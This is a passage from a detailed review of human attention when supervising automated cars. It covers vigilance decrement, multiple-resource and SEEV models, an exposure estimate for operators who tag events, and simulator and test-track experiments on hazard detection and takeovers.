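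The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those in the switching group. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

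This last result matters most for tagging. The people with the least to do performed best, which boredom alone can't explain. A better explanation is that people gave their attention to whatever seemed to need it. They could see tracking and fuel management get worse when neglected, but they usually learned nothing new from checking a routine that was working. The rarer the failures, the less each check seems to achieve, and the more sense it makes to spend the time on a task that visibly needs doing.

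By this reasoning, giving the operator recording work creates the conditions for complacency. But the comparison has limits, because participants had to do tracking and fuel management throughout the session, whereas tagging an event takes a few seconds every so often. An operator who reads diagnostic messages throughout the drive is closer to the participants with several tasks, but one who records six events an hour is much closer to those who only monitored.

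Performance in the experiment suffered when reliability was constant, whether high or low, which complicates the usual account that people relax because the automation is good. Frequent software updates might therefore protect test operators' attention a little, because the car keeps changing. Repeated laps of one route would have the opposite effect. However, the simulated automation changed every ten minutes, and a car that changes from week to week may not feel variable to the person supervising it.

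Parasuraman and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that people cannot monitor. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and each had to include enough failures to measure detection. On the road, a test operator may wait days for a failure that matters. The simulation therefore shows that people can monitor well when failures are fairly common, which is easier than monitoring on the road.

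### Touching, speaking and reading

Some pairs of tasks go together better than others. A driver can talk while steering but can't read a letter while watching the road. Earlier theories treated attention as one general pool of effort and had trouble explaining such differences. The psychologist Christopher Wickens compared over 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once and found that the tasks interfered less when they used different mental structures. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), divides those structures along four lines:

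- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out a response
- spatial information, as against words
- seeing, as against hearing
- focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, as against ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field

Finding the icon for a touchscreen tag requires focal vision, and so does recognising a hazard. A spoken tag requires neither the eyes nor a hand. Tasks that use separate resources should interfere with each other less, though they can still interfere.

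*Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (Horrey and Wickens, 2003) calculates how much two tasks conflict. It gives each pair of resources a conflict value, from 0 if the tasks can share perfectly to 1 if they can't share at all. The value is 0.8 when both tasks need focal vision, and 0.2 when one needs focal vision and the other needs speech. The conflict score is the sum of the values for all the resources the two tasks use.

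The same values can rank recording tasks, given some assumptions. Horrey and Wickens coded city driving as a mix of focal vision, ambient vision, spatial thinking and hand movements. Suppose an operator watching an ADS drive needs only focal vision and spatial thinking. A touch tag needs focal vision, a verbal decision about the event type, and a hand movement. Reading a message needs focal vision and verbal thinking, and a spoken tag needs verbal thinking and speech.

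| Recording task | Conflict while the ADS drives | Conflict while the operator steers after a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touch tag | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Reading a message | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Spoken tag | 1.7 | 3.8 |

A spoken tag conflicts with the operator's main task about half as much as a touch tag. Timing matters as much as method, since a spoken tag made just after a takeover scores slightly higher than a touch tag made while the car drives itself. These scores only rank the combinations of method and timing. They don't measure seconds lost or hazards missed, and the conflict values rest on expert judgement.

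Speech can also demand more than the table indicates. Horrey and Wickens rated hearing and repeating a phone number as more demanding than reading it aloud from a screen, presumably because the driver has to remember the digits. Similarly, an operator can easily say "hard brake" into a microphone but may find it harder to describe from memory why the car braked.

They tested their model on 25 people driving in a simulator. The drivers read back phone numbers shown just below the horizon, shown on a display near the middle console, or played over the speakers. The model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the second task delayed responses to road hazards. Wickens later called this a great success, but the figure rests on three data points, and a straight line often passes close to three points. The model could not predict the effect on lane keeping at all. Drivers seem to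 have protected their steering, partly because ambient vision lets a person hold a lane while glancing down. Their hazard detection and their performance on the phone-number task suffered instead.

This finding is more worrying for a test operator than for an ordinary driver. During a glance away from the road, people keep their lane fairly well but detect hazards badly, and the ADS takes over the lane keeping and leaves the operator with the hazard detection. The operator also loses a cue to look up. A driver who looks at a screen for too long may notice the car drifting, but the ADS keeps the car in its lane.

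Wickens considers the theory most useful when tasks together demand more than a person can give. When there is capacity to spare, adding a task need not harm performance. An operator supervising a smooth drive usually has plenty to spare, so the theory gives little reason to expect a spoken tag on an empty road to do harm. A touch tag still interferes with watching the road, because the operator can't look at the tablet and the road at once, however much mental capacity is left.

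### Where the operator will look

A related model, SEEV, describes where people look in terms of salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes and head to it. Expectancy is how often a place provides useful information, and value is the relevance of that information multiplied by the importance of the task. In one version, salience makes a look more likely, effort makes it less likely, and expectancy is multiplied by value.

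Most of these terms favour looking at a tablet that prompts for a tag. The tablet lights up or makes a sound, so it is salient. Expectancy is high because the operator knows that each prompt needs a response. Looking at the tablet takes some effort, since a centre-stack screen sits well below and to one side of the road. The road has far greater value, because a missed hazard can kill someone. But when an ADS is handling the road well, most looks at the road reveal nothing the operator needs to act on, so expectancy falls, which lowers the product of expectancy and value.

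SEEV therefore predicts that operators will look at the tablet promptly and look at the road less as the system improves, even if they never decide to be careless. It also suggests keeping the screen silent until the operator uses it, which makes it less salient than one that prompts for an answer, and placing it close to the line of sight, so that looking at it and away again takes less effort. The second change could backfire because it also makes looking at the screen more tempting. Sounds can pull people away from a more important task, an effect Wickens calls auditory preemption. A chime that prompts the operator for a tag could therefore undo some of the benefit of letting them answer by voice.

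An operator who looks back at the road may still miss what has changed. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended SEEV to cover whether people notice unexpected events, and checked the extended model against data from studies of pilots. They focused on inconspicuous events that begin outside the centre of vision. A hazard that appears while the operator is looking at a tablet is similar. Movement normally draws the eye, but the operator has missed the start of the movement and looks back at a scene with one more object in it. The pilot data are only indirect evidence about operators on a street, who look back at the place where the hazard is likely to be.

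### A simple estimate of the exposure

None of these theories predicts how many hazards an operator would miss because of tagging, but a rough model can give the scale. A hazard here is a situation that the ADS will mishandle unless the operator steps in. The model assumes that hazards arrive at random, that each tag takes one continuous look away from the road, and that the operator would otherwise catch every hazard.

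Let *r* be the number of tags an hour, *g* the seconds spent looking away for each one, and *m* the response margin in seconds. If a hazard appears in the last *m* seconds of the look, the operator still has time. If it appears earlier, the operator looks up too late. Each tag therefore creates *g − m* dangerous seconds, as long as *g* is greater than *m*, and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour:

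Share of hazards missed through tagging = *r*(*g − m*) / 3600

If an operator makes six tags an hour, each taking an assumed three seconds, and the margin is 1.2 seconds, the low end of the range calculated from the NTSB's Tempe data, the operator is exposed for 10.8 seconds an hour and misses 0.3 percent of hazards. Six tags an hour is reasonable for an immature system, since the Munich test car disengaged about once every 13 minutes.

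The table uses the same margin but varies the pattern of looking. Its third row uses the highest disengagement rate in California's records, three per mile, for a car averaging 20 mph.

| What the operator does in an hour | Dangerous seconds | Share of hazards missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 tags, one 3-second look each | 10.8 | 0.3% |
| 6 tags, two 1.5-second looks each | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| 60 tags, one 3-second look each | 108 | 3% |
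| 120 two-second looks at system messages | 96 | 2.7% |

Splitting one long look into two short ones cuts the exposure by two thirds if the operator really checks the road in between. Reading messages is much riskier than occasional tagging because the looks, though shorter, are far more frequent.

Hazards and tags are not independent, however, because operators tag when something unusual has happened, often in a difficult place. If hazards are ten times more likely during the dangerous seconds than at other times, the share in the first row rises from 0.3 to about 3 percent. If the operator waits for a quiet stretch where hazards are a fifth as likely, it falls to 0.06 percent. A fleet that meets 100 such hazards a year would have about three late reactions a year at the higher share and one in about 17 years at the lower. The timing of a tag could therefore matter more than the design of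 the screen, which is a reason to avoid prompts that expire after ten seconds.

Average glance times can mislead in this model. Suppose that nine tags in ten take a glance of 0.9 seconds and the tenth takes 3.9, perhaps because the operator can't find the icon. The average is 1.2 seconds, which seems to fit within the margin, but the operator could still miss a hazard during the long glances. A developer that times its operators would need to know how often they take very long, as well as the average.

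The model also includes only the time when the operator's eyes are off the road. If the operator needs another five seconds to work out what the traffic is doing, and reacts no better during that time than while looking at the tablet, the figure in the first row rises from 0.3 to 1.1 percent. The model doesn't include habit either. An operator who has looked away a thousand times without incident may begin to look away for longer or in riskier places, because each uneventful look makes the next seem safer.

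The largest omission is tagging's effect on attention during the rest of the hour. In the first row, the operator looks at the tablet for 18 seconds and could be watching the road for the other 3,582. If tagging kept the operator alert enough to catch an extra 0.3 percent of all hazards during that time, it would cancel the harm done by the glances. If it tired the operator enough to miss another 1 percent, the total harm would be more than four times as great. Both effects are small compared with the loss of about 10 percent that Mackworth found after half an hour. Recording's effect on alertness could therefore matter more than how long the operator looks at the screen, and the theories disagree about whether recording makes operators more alert or tires them.

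## Controlled experiments on watching alone

That estimate assumed that an operator who never tags would catch every hazard. Several research groups have tested people in roughly that position, supervising an automated car with no other work, and they fell well short of catching every hazard. The participants didn't record events for engineers, so these experiments can't show how much tagging worsens performance, but they provide a baseline for measuring it.

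### Parked cars in the fog

For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people at Texas Tech University supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. The car could not detect vehicles stopped at an intersection with their front end in its lane, so the participants had to spot them among others that had stopped safely. McWilliams and Ward give the sample size as 22.

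The drivers detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and their reactions slowed, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Afterwards they rated the work as demanding and distressing, and their answers suggested that they had struggled to stay engaged.

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment to test whether the amount there was to watch mattered. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging just under 20 years old, sat in a simulator that drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. They handed in their phones and watches beforehand and did not know exactly how long the drive would last. Each stopped car came out of the fog 175 feet ahead, stayed visible for about a third of a second and vanished. Drivers were to press a button on the steering wheel if the car stuck out 15 inches into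 the lane, as about one in 19 did.

Half the drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds, and the other half every four seconds. In each group, the cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when they passed cars more often and when they couldn't predict the side, and pace had the larger effect. Detection also fell between the first ten minutes and the next ten, with no clear decline after that.

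Over the whole drive, detection fell by 20 percent in the most demanding condition, where drivers met 16 dangerous cars in each ten-minute period, and by 6 percent in the least demanding one, where they met 8. If these figures are percentage points, the declines amount to about three extra misses per ten-minute period in the most demanding condition and about half a miss in the least demanding.

Greenlee and colleagues took the results as support for the overload theory, but people would score lower on a harder task under almost any theory, even in the first minute. A better test is whether performance falls faster when there is more to inspect. On average it did, but the differences in decline were not statistically significant. With only 15 drivers in each of the four groups, the experiment may have been too small to show whether the effect is real.

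The drivers became less able to tell a dangerous car from a safe one and more reluctant to press the button. The practice drive may explain some of the reluctance, but not the loss of ability. One car in ten was dangerous in that drive, and drivers may have needed time to adjust afterwards.

Drivers rated their workload above the midpoint of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers strains such as mental demand, effort and frustration. The ratings did not differ between the groups, although detection performance did. Drivers may therefore be poor judges of when watching has become too much for them, which would be a problem for a fleet that relied on operators to ask for a break.

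In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers have to stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening, and gets worse as time passes". That conclusion is too strong for ordinary traffic, because a driver in this simulator who blinked at the wrong moment could lose much of the time available to judge a car, while a pedestrian on a real street usually stays in view for several seconds.

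The drivers never took control but pressed a button when they saw something wrong, much as a crew tags events with Nvidia's dashboard button. If test operators' tags become less frequent in the same way, a fleet would collect fewer of them after the first ten minutes of a stint even if the car behaved no better, and an engineer might mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

### The same task made easier

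*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the parked-car task in Germany. Twenty-eight people each completed two hour-long simulated night drives at 80 km/h. They steered by hand against gusts of wind in one drive and supervised automated steering in the other. A parked car appeared about 80 metres ahead every four to six seconds and stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the fog.

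The drivers' accuracy was 98.8 percent under automation and 98.9 percent when they steered. They responded slightly faster under automation for about the first 20 minutes, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in any single ten-minute period.

The physical signs of fatigue were much clearer. Scanlon and colleagues recorded brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), using a full cap of electrodes and a smaller set worn around the ear. They measured alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second that tends to rise with mental fatigue. After conversion from decibels, alpha power was about a third higher under automation on the small set and about 50% higher on the cap. It also rose during both drives, mostly early on. The drivers' eyes were also more closed under automation, by a factor of about three in the last ten minutes.

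One explanation is that the task was so easy that tired people could still do it, in which case the fatigue might matter if a hazard were less obvious. Another is that these measures partly reflect a relaxed state that does little harm. Scanlon and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the decline in the harder Texas task supports it. But we can't tell from their own experiment which explanation is right, because the drivers made hardly any errors to compare.

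The participants also took a five-minute reaction test. Their average reaction time was 307 milliseconds before driving, 323 after the first hour and 324 after the second. At the speed of the car in Tempe, the extra 16 milliseconds would add about a foot of travel. This slowing is a minor danger compared with failing to notice a hazard or deciding too late to act on it.

EEG showed changes earlier than the other measures. Alpha power had clearly risen by the second ten-minute period, eyelid closure by the third, and weaving within the lane, which could be measured only in the manual drive, by the fifth. Lane keeping can't be used to detect fatigue in an operator who isn't steering, so an early physical sign would be useful. However, a measure can reach statistical significance sooner because it is less noisy, and Scanlon and colleagues did not show that a rise in alpha power predicts a missed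 hazard.

Greenlee and colleagues have since compared manual and automated driving using their own harder task. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary, drivers in both conditions detected fewer hazards as the 40 minutes went on. They became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones only under automation, where they also became more prone to false alarms. Detection has fallen in all three experiments, but the false alarm results are inconsistent, since false alarms stayed level in the 2018 experiment and fell in the follow-up.

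### Disagreement about workload

Participants in Scanlon and colleagues' study rated the automated hour as less work than the manual one (7.0 against 8.2 on a scale from 0 to 20). McWilliams and Ward found that drivers in earlier studies also often gave lower workload ratings after automated driving, and they treat such ratings as a sign of underload. These low ratings appear to contradict the high workload that Greenlee and colleagues reported.

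The conflict is smaller than it looks because the Texas follow-up compared ratings with the midpoint of the scale rather than with a manual drive, and supervising can be tiring but still less work than steering. The difference in difficulty between the two tasks probably explains much of the remaining conflict. Drivers who had a third of a second to judge each car rated their workload above the midpoint, while those who had 3.5 seconds rated it below.

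Within an hour, a test operator might watch an ADS handle a busy junction, which could resemble the fog task, and an empty road at night, which could resemble the easier one. An average rating for the whole shift would hide this difference, and it could also hide whether the operator tagged an event during a strained moment or a dull one.

### Whether supervising a car is a vigilance task

The fog experiment resembles Mackworth's clock test more than it resembles driving on a street. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, asked how closely driving research matches the studies that established the vigilance decrement. They listed 18 features of the situations studied in the most cited vigilance papers of each decade since the 1940s. These included a lone observer, rare signals, frequent background events and a long watch. They then checked 69 tasks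 from 39 publications on driving for these features.

Tasks that were part of normal driving had an average of 36 percent of the features, or between six and seven of the 18. The closest match had 12. Tasks outside normal driving had an average of 64 percent. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that there is little overlap between the well-known decrement and the tasks researchers have used to study vigilance in driving.

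This is a fair warning against applying Mackworth's numbers to driving, but the average of 36 percent exaggerates the mismatch. For the driving tasks, the publications left 46 percent of the features unspecified, so the tasks clearly differed from the classic ones on about 18 percent. Of the features that were specified, the driving tasks matched about two thirds, compared with roughly three quarters for the other tasks. Much of the gap comes from incomplete reporting. For example, the publications stated a signal rate for only 21 percent of the driving tasks.

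A count of features also can't show which ones matter. Other traffic was present in 91 percent of the on-road driving tasks but 48 percent of those in simulators. Traffic might keep drivers alert or tire them, and the overlap score would be the same either way.

Another objection is that artificial displays might cause the decrement. In 2014, Szalma and colleagues reported that people who watched for signals while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene did not get worse over time. But performance did fall in the Texas simulated drives, which were also moving scenes. Realism alone doesn't prevent the decrement, although the German experiment suggests that an easy task may.

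Researchers also have to choose between a realistic number of hazards and precise measurement. Drivers in the fog met 32 or 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, while the Munich test car disengaged about three times in the same period. Frequent hazards let researchers trace each driver's decline, but drivers also learn to expect them. Nine of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward list measured responses to a single critical event. This is closer to an operator's experience, but one response per driver can't show how that driver changed over time.

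### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees with rare events on a Swedish test track. The automated car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, almost without fault. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

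In the first of three experiments, 30 people were briefly instructed to supervise the car and got no reminders to pay attention. The researchers had programmed the car to brake for the obstacle. Only six people steered, one of them before the car braked. Eleven had looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The longest off-road glance lasted 39.6 seconds, longer than any in Tempe. The driver was looking at the middle of the steering wheel. The instructions had banned phones, so drivers evidently can stop watching the road even without a show to distract them.

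In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. All 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away too much, and the reminders worked. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The 60 drivers in the third also had half an hour of training, which included a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the bag or the inflatable car. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, rounds this up to one third.

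Victor and colleagues describe these drivers as crashing with their eyes on the object. Their detailed figures complicate this. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of the 44 who avoided the object. Those percentages correspond to six people and three people:

| Gaze in the last five seconds | Drivers | Crashed |
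| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked away at least once | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| Kept their eyes on the road ahead | 51 | 10 (20%) |

Looking away was therefore associated with a much higher risk of crashing, though nine people are too few for a precise estimate. But a fifth of the drivers who kept watching also crashed. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed were looking ahead for the whole of the last five seconds. Across both experiments, 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed had been watching the road.

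Trust seems to explain many of these crashes. Drivers who crashed rated their trust that the car would handle the situation at just over 6 out of 7 on average, while the others averaged below 4. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, analysed the same event with 76 drivers and found that only those with high trust crashed. However, the drivers gave their ratings after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle without braking may say they trusted the car because that is the easiest explanation.

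Still, the drivers' accounts are consistent with how little time they had. Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and one recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds. If the car could brake as hard as the one in Tempe, it needed 21 metres to stop, so full braking had to start within about 1.9 seconds. With the reaction time assumed for Tempe, the response margin was 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. Steering around the object may have allowed somewhat longer. Waiting a second to see what the car will do uses up as much of that margin as looking at a tablet for a second.

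Holding the wheel didn't help. Half the drivers in the third experiment also received reminders to keep their hands on it, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who received no reminders. Uber's requirement that operators hover their hands over the wheel might have saved some time once an operator had decided to act, but the operator would still have had to make that decision.

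Eye tracking can measure how long an operator looks away from the road to tag an event, but it can't detect whether the operator is ready to intervene once they look back. The obstacle on the track was briefly visible 14 seconds before the car reached it. Seven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment did not notice it then, or weren't sure they had, although they were looking towards it. An operator composing a spoken tag could look just as attentive on camera while thinking about the last event.

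The 28 percent figure is not an estimate of how often test operators would crash, because the drivers knew they were in a study, with test leaders in the car and no other traffic. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Pipkorn points out that simulators have a similar problem, since people take more risks when nothing can hurt them. In her view, simulators can reproduce the direction of an effect but not reliably its size.

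Warning drivers made a large difference. Nobody crashed when Pipkorn and colleagues tested automation that asked the driver to take over before the same obstacle appeared. Test operators often get no such warning.

Attention can remain divided after a successful takeover. In an experiment on public roads, Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving. Uber's ten-second tagging prompt could have fallen within a similar period. But Pipkorn's drivers had been free to ignore the road before the request, and an operator who was already watching it should need less time to readjust.

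### What training and long shifts might change

Victor and colleagues excluded anyone who worked as a test driver or helped develop automated driving, and Pipkorn did the same. This made their participants more like ordinary car owners, but it removed the people most like test operators. The Texas participants were mostly students who took part for course credit. Applying either set of results to professional operators therefore requires some guesswork.

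Experience of failures is probably the most important difference. An operator who takes over several times an hour has little reason to assume that the car will brake for an obstacle. The second Volvo experiment partly tested this. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so the earlier fault had not made every driver wary. But if the driver didn't steer, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have taught some drivers that it corrects its own mistakes. Test operators see failures that the car doesn't correct, at least until better software makes them rare.

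Operators on a familiar loop also know better where to look, and drivers in the fog did better when they could predict which side to watch. But this knowledge helps only with hazards they expect. Uber's cars had driven thousands of times along the stretch of road where one of them hit Herzberg as she crossed.

Classroom training may help less than experience on the road. In the third Volvo experiment, 27 percent of drivers crashed after a half-hour lesson, compared with 31 percent in the second experiment, where drivers had only read a short manual. The groups were small and faced partly different obstacles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Uber's longer course also included practice on a closed track, where operators could learn what it feels like to take over in time.

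These experiments provide almost no evidence about long shifts. None of the 20 papers McWilliams and Ward listed used a drive longer than an hour, which is about a tenth of a shift in Tempe. Detection in the fog levelled off after about ten minutes, but there is no reason to assume it would stay level until the end of a night shift. Scanlon and colleagues' participants arrived rested, but after an hour of supervising, their average sleepiness had risen from 2.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means sleepy but able to stay awake without difficulty.

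A developer could study this with its own staff. Uber, for example, could have staged the same kind of unexpected crossing on its closed track for some operators in the first hour of a shift and for others in the ninth.

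## Controlled experiments that add a second task

People miss hazards even when their only task is to watch an automated car drive. A second task could make this worse by taking attention from the road, or better by keeping them alert. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly with tasks unrelated to recording events, such as typing on a phone or answering quiz questions aloud. Most of the results therefore apply to recording events only by analogy.

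### Reading and typing on a test track

In *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from a second task on a closed track in Germany. Thirteen drivers accelerated to 60 km/h, let a lane-keeping system steer and took their hands off the wheel. Twenty seconds later, a sound signalled them to take control. The drivers did this with no second task, while reading a tongue twister aloud from a phone, and while typing one.

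With no other task, participants had their hands on the wheel an average of 0.74 seconds after the sound. Reading increased this to 1.03 seconds (40 percent longer) and typing to 1.21 seconds (63 percent longer). At the speed of the car in Tempe, the extra time would add about 19 feet of travel for reading and 30 feet for typing.

In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) followed this with a test of 14 drivers in Austria, in a car that controlled its speed as well as its steering. In one task, the drivers read colour names on a phone and said what colour each word was printed in, which is hard when the word "red" appears in yellow. In another, they felt for three screws in a bag of chocolate balls. They also typed a given text backwards on the phone. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked, and a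 sound was again the signal to take over.

| Task at 50 km/h | Average look at the task | Average look at the road | Time to take control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 15.8 seconds | 0.76 seconds |
| Naming colours | 2.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
| Finding screws by touch | 5.0 seconds | 11.7 seconds | 1.38 seconds |
| Typing backwards | 3.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1.35 seconds |

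At 30 km/h, typing nearly doubled the time drivers needed to take control, from 0.82 to 1.60 seconds. The samples are too small to estimate these delays precisely, but every task made drivers slower to take control in both tests.

The most surprising result is that drivers who were feeling the screws in the bag spent most of their time looking at the road, yet took over more slowly than those who were reading colours. They probably lost time getting a hand out of the bag. Some may also have looked into the bag for long periods, since the length of these looks varied enormously between drivers. An operator's hand has less distance to travel from a dashboard button to the wheel, but tagging an event can still delay a takeover if it occupies a hand, even when it doesn't require a glance.

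These takeover times probably understate the danger for a test operator. The drivers heard a sound exactly when they needed to act, and it came after the same interval on every run, so some may have expected it. There was also nothing on the track to avoid. Putting both hands on the wheel takes much less time than working out what is happening, so a fast hand movement is weak evidence that a driver understands the situation. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, cites earlier research in which drivers needed 7 to 12 seconds after a takeover request to regain awareness of their situation. An operator who has glanced away for two seconds would need less time.

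An operator who gets no warning looks up only when the glance is over, so the length of the glance matters more than the reaction to a sound. The exposure estimate from attention theory assumed one three-second look per tag. The drivers in Austria averaged 3.5 seconds per look while typing at 50 km/h, and they looked back at the road nearly five times in 20 seconds. Subtracting the estimate's 1.2-second response margin leaves about 2.3 dangerous seconds per look. A note that takes 20 seconds to type would expose the operator for about 11 seconds, as much as six single-look tags spread over an hour.

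Typing backwards on a hand-held phone is harder than typing an ordinary note, so the true figure could be lower. The comparison still supports Uber's decision to allow only tags of one or two touches while the car was moving, as well as designs such as Nvidia's button, which let the operator write the description later.

The drivers adjusted to danger they could anticipate. In Austria, they looked at the colour words for 4.4 seconds at a time at 30 km/h and 2.1 seconds at 50 km/h, so the car covered slightly less ground during each look at the higher speed. When typing, they shortened their looks less, so the distance covered per look rose from about 39 to 49 metres. In Germany, drivers looked up from the phone more often as they approached a curve. Test operators who choose when to tag could make similar adjustments, but these would not protect them from a hazard that appears after they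 have looked away.

Distrust of the automation didn't keep the drivers' eyes on the road either. In Germany, 11 of the 13 drivers said they trusted the automation when they had no other task, and only three said they did while typing. Yet the drivers looked at the road least while typing. A test operator may become absorbed in a screen even when they know the car is unreliable.

### Talking during a takeover

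Conversation seems to do less harm. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had drivers in a simulator respond to a moving pedestrian or a stationary crash scene while doing no other task, holding a conversation, or doing a task that loaded their working memory. The type of hazard mattered most. Drivers took longer over the pedestrian events and handled them less consistently, while the added tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. The researchers had expected the added tasks to slow the drivers or make their control less stable, especially when a pedestrian was involved.

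An earlier simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2016) had a similar result. According to Pandey's summary, a verbal task didn't change how long drivers took to take over and had only minor effects on how well they did it. Heavier traffic made takeovers slower and worse.

These results are encouraging for spoken tags, but the drivers in Gold's experiment heard a sound when they needed to take over. The experiment therefore tested how well people respond while talking, not whether they would notice a silent failure. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it had no such warning. An operator who is describing the last event aloud might take over smoothly when alerted but be slow to notice a failure without an alert.

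### Questions that helped people keep watching

The best evidence that a second task can help comes from Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*. They had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. An oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 vehicles crossed the centre line. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a vehicle cross the line.

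One group only watched. The other two also heard eight recorded questions, at irregular intervals averaging five or six minutes, and answered yes or no aloud. One of these groups got simple general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other got questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look for the answer on the right side of the road.

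| Group | Hazards detected | Average misses out of 68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| Questions about the road | 94.5% | 3.7 |

General-knowledge questions therefore prevented more than half the misses. The advantage was clearest in the second half of the drive. Detection in the general-knowledge group fell between the first and second quarters and then held steady, while in the other two groups it kept falling until the third quarter. The general-knowledge group was also better at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones and less reluctant to respond.

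The questions did not speed up responses. Across all three groups, average response time rose from 1.03 seconds in the first quarter of the drive to 1.11 in the last. The added delay matters less than the misses, since a car at the speed of the one in Tempe travels about six feet in that time.

Mishler and Chen concluded that both overload and underload contribute to the vigilance decrement. If boredom were the only cause, both sets of questions should have helped, and if overload were the only cause, both should have done harm. They suggested that the road questions made people more alert but also competed with watching for oncoming vehicles, because both tasks required vision, and that the two effects cancelled out.

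That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. No question came at the same moment as a hazard, so participants could not have missed a vehicle simply because they were looking for a speed sign. They may have kept checking the right-hand side between questions in case the next one asked about something there, while the dangerous vehicles all came from the opposite lane. The road questions may also have had no effect. If participants did keep checking the right-hand side, an operator looking for events to tag might also watch the wrong part of the scene.

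Earlier experiments in manual driving also found benefits from a second task. According to Mishler and Chen's review, Atchley and Chan (2011) gave drivers a word-association task during a long simulated drive, and their lane keeping and steering improved. Drory (1985) found that simulated truck driving improved when drivers had a brief voice exchange every 15 minutes. Gershon and colleagues (2009) reported benefits from multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Steering gives a driver constant feedback that a supervisor doesn't get, so these results are weaker evidence about automated cars than the 3.4-point difference in detection among people who were only watching.

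Other tasks in the same review made people worse at watching. Helton and Russell had people watch for a rare letter while holding words or positions in memory, and their detection declined more steeply than without the memory task. In a 2018 analysis of many experiments, phone use made drivers worse at detecting hazards and more likely to crash. Mishler and Chen point out that the helpful tasks tended to be brief and infrequent, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous, to load memory and to overlap with the watching.

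### Whether tagging could have the same benefit

There is a reasonable case that tagging could also make operators more alert. A tag is brief, and an operator who makes six an hour is interrupted about half as often as the people who answered questions. Tagging also requires the operator to notice something on the road, which answering a general-knowledge question does not. The questions raised detection by 3.4 percentage points. In the earlier estimate, operators making six three-second tags an hour missed 0.3 percent of hazards during those tags, or about 3 percent if hazards cluster around the events they tag. A gain in alertness as large as the one from the questions would offset even the higher figure.

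The tasks that helped drivers were spoken, while a visual search task brought no measurable gain. The results therefore support spoken tagging much more strongly than tagging on a tablet. The experiment also kept hazards and questions apart, so it measured how well people watched the road between questions, but not whether they watched less well during them. This gap matters because events worth tagging often occur where another hazard is likely.

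Tagging is also poorly timed to relieve boredom. The questions in the experiments arrived whether or not anything had happened, but an operator has nothing to tag during a long, uneventful stretch, when boredom should be worst. These stretches get longer as the software improves. Looking for events to record might still keep an operator more alert, but that differs from answering questions, and these experiments didn't test it.

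Finally, an operator doesn't need to record anything to get the benefit. A question about the calendar worked at least as well as one about the road, so talking with a colleague in the passenger seat or taking a short radio call from the base might have the same effect. The possible gain in alertness is a good reason to give a lone operator some conversation, but a weak reason to give them the tagging as well.

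Any of these measures might also become less effective over time. Mishler and Chen's participants heard only eight questions and finished within an hour. An operator who hears similar questions every few minutes during a ten-hour shift might start answering them without thinking, much as Bainbridge said people could write down readings without noticing them.

### Participants who flagged events

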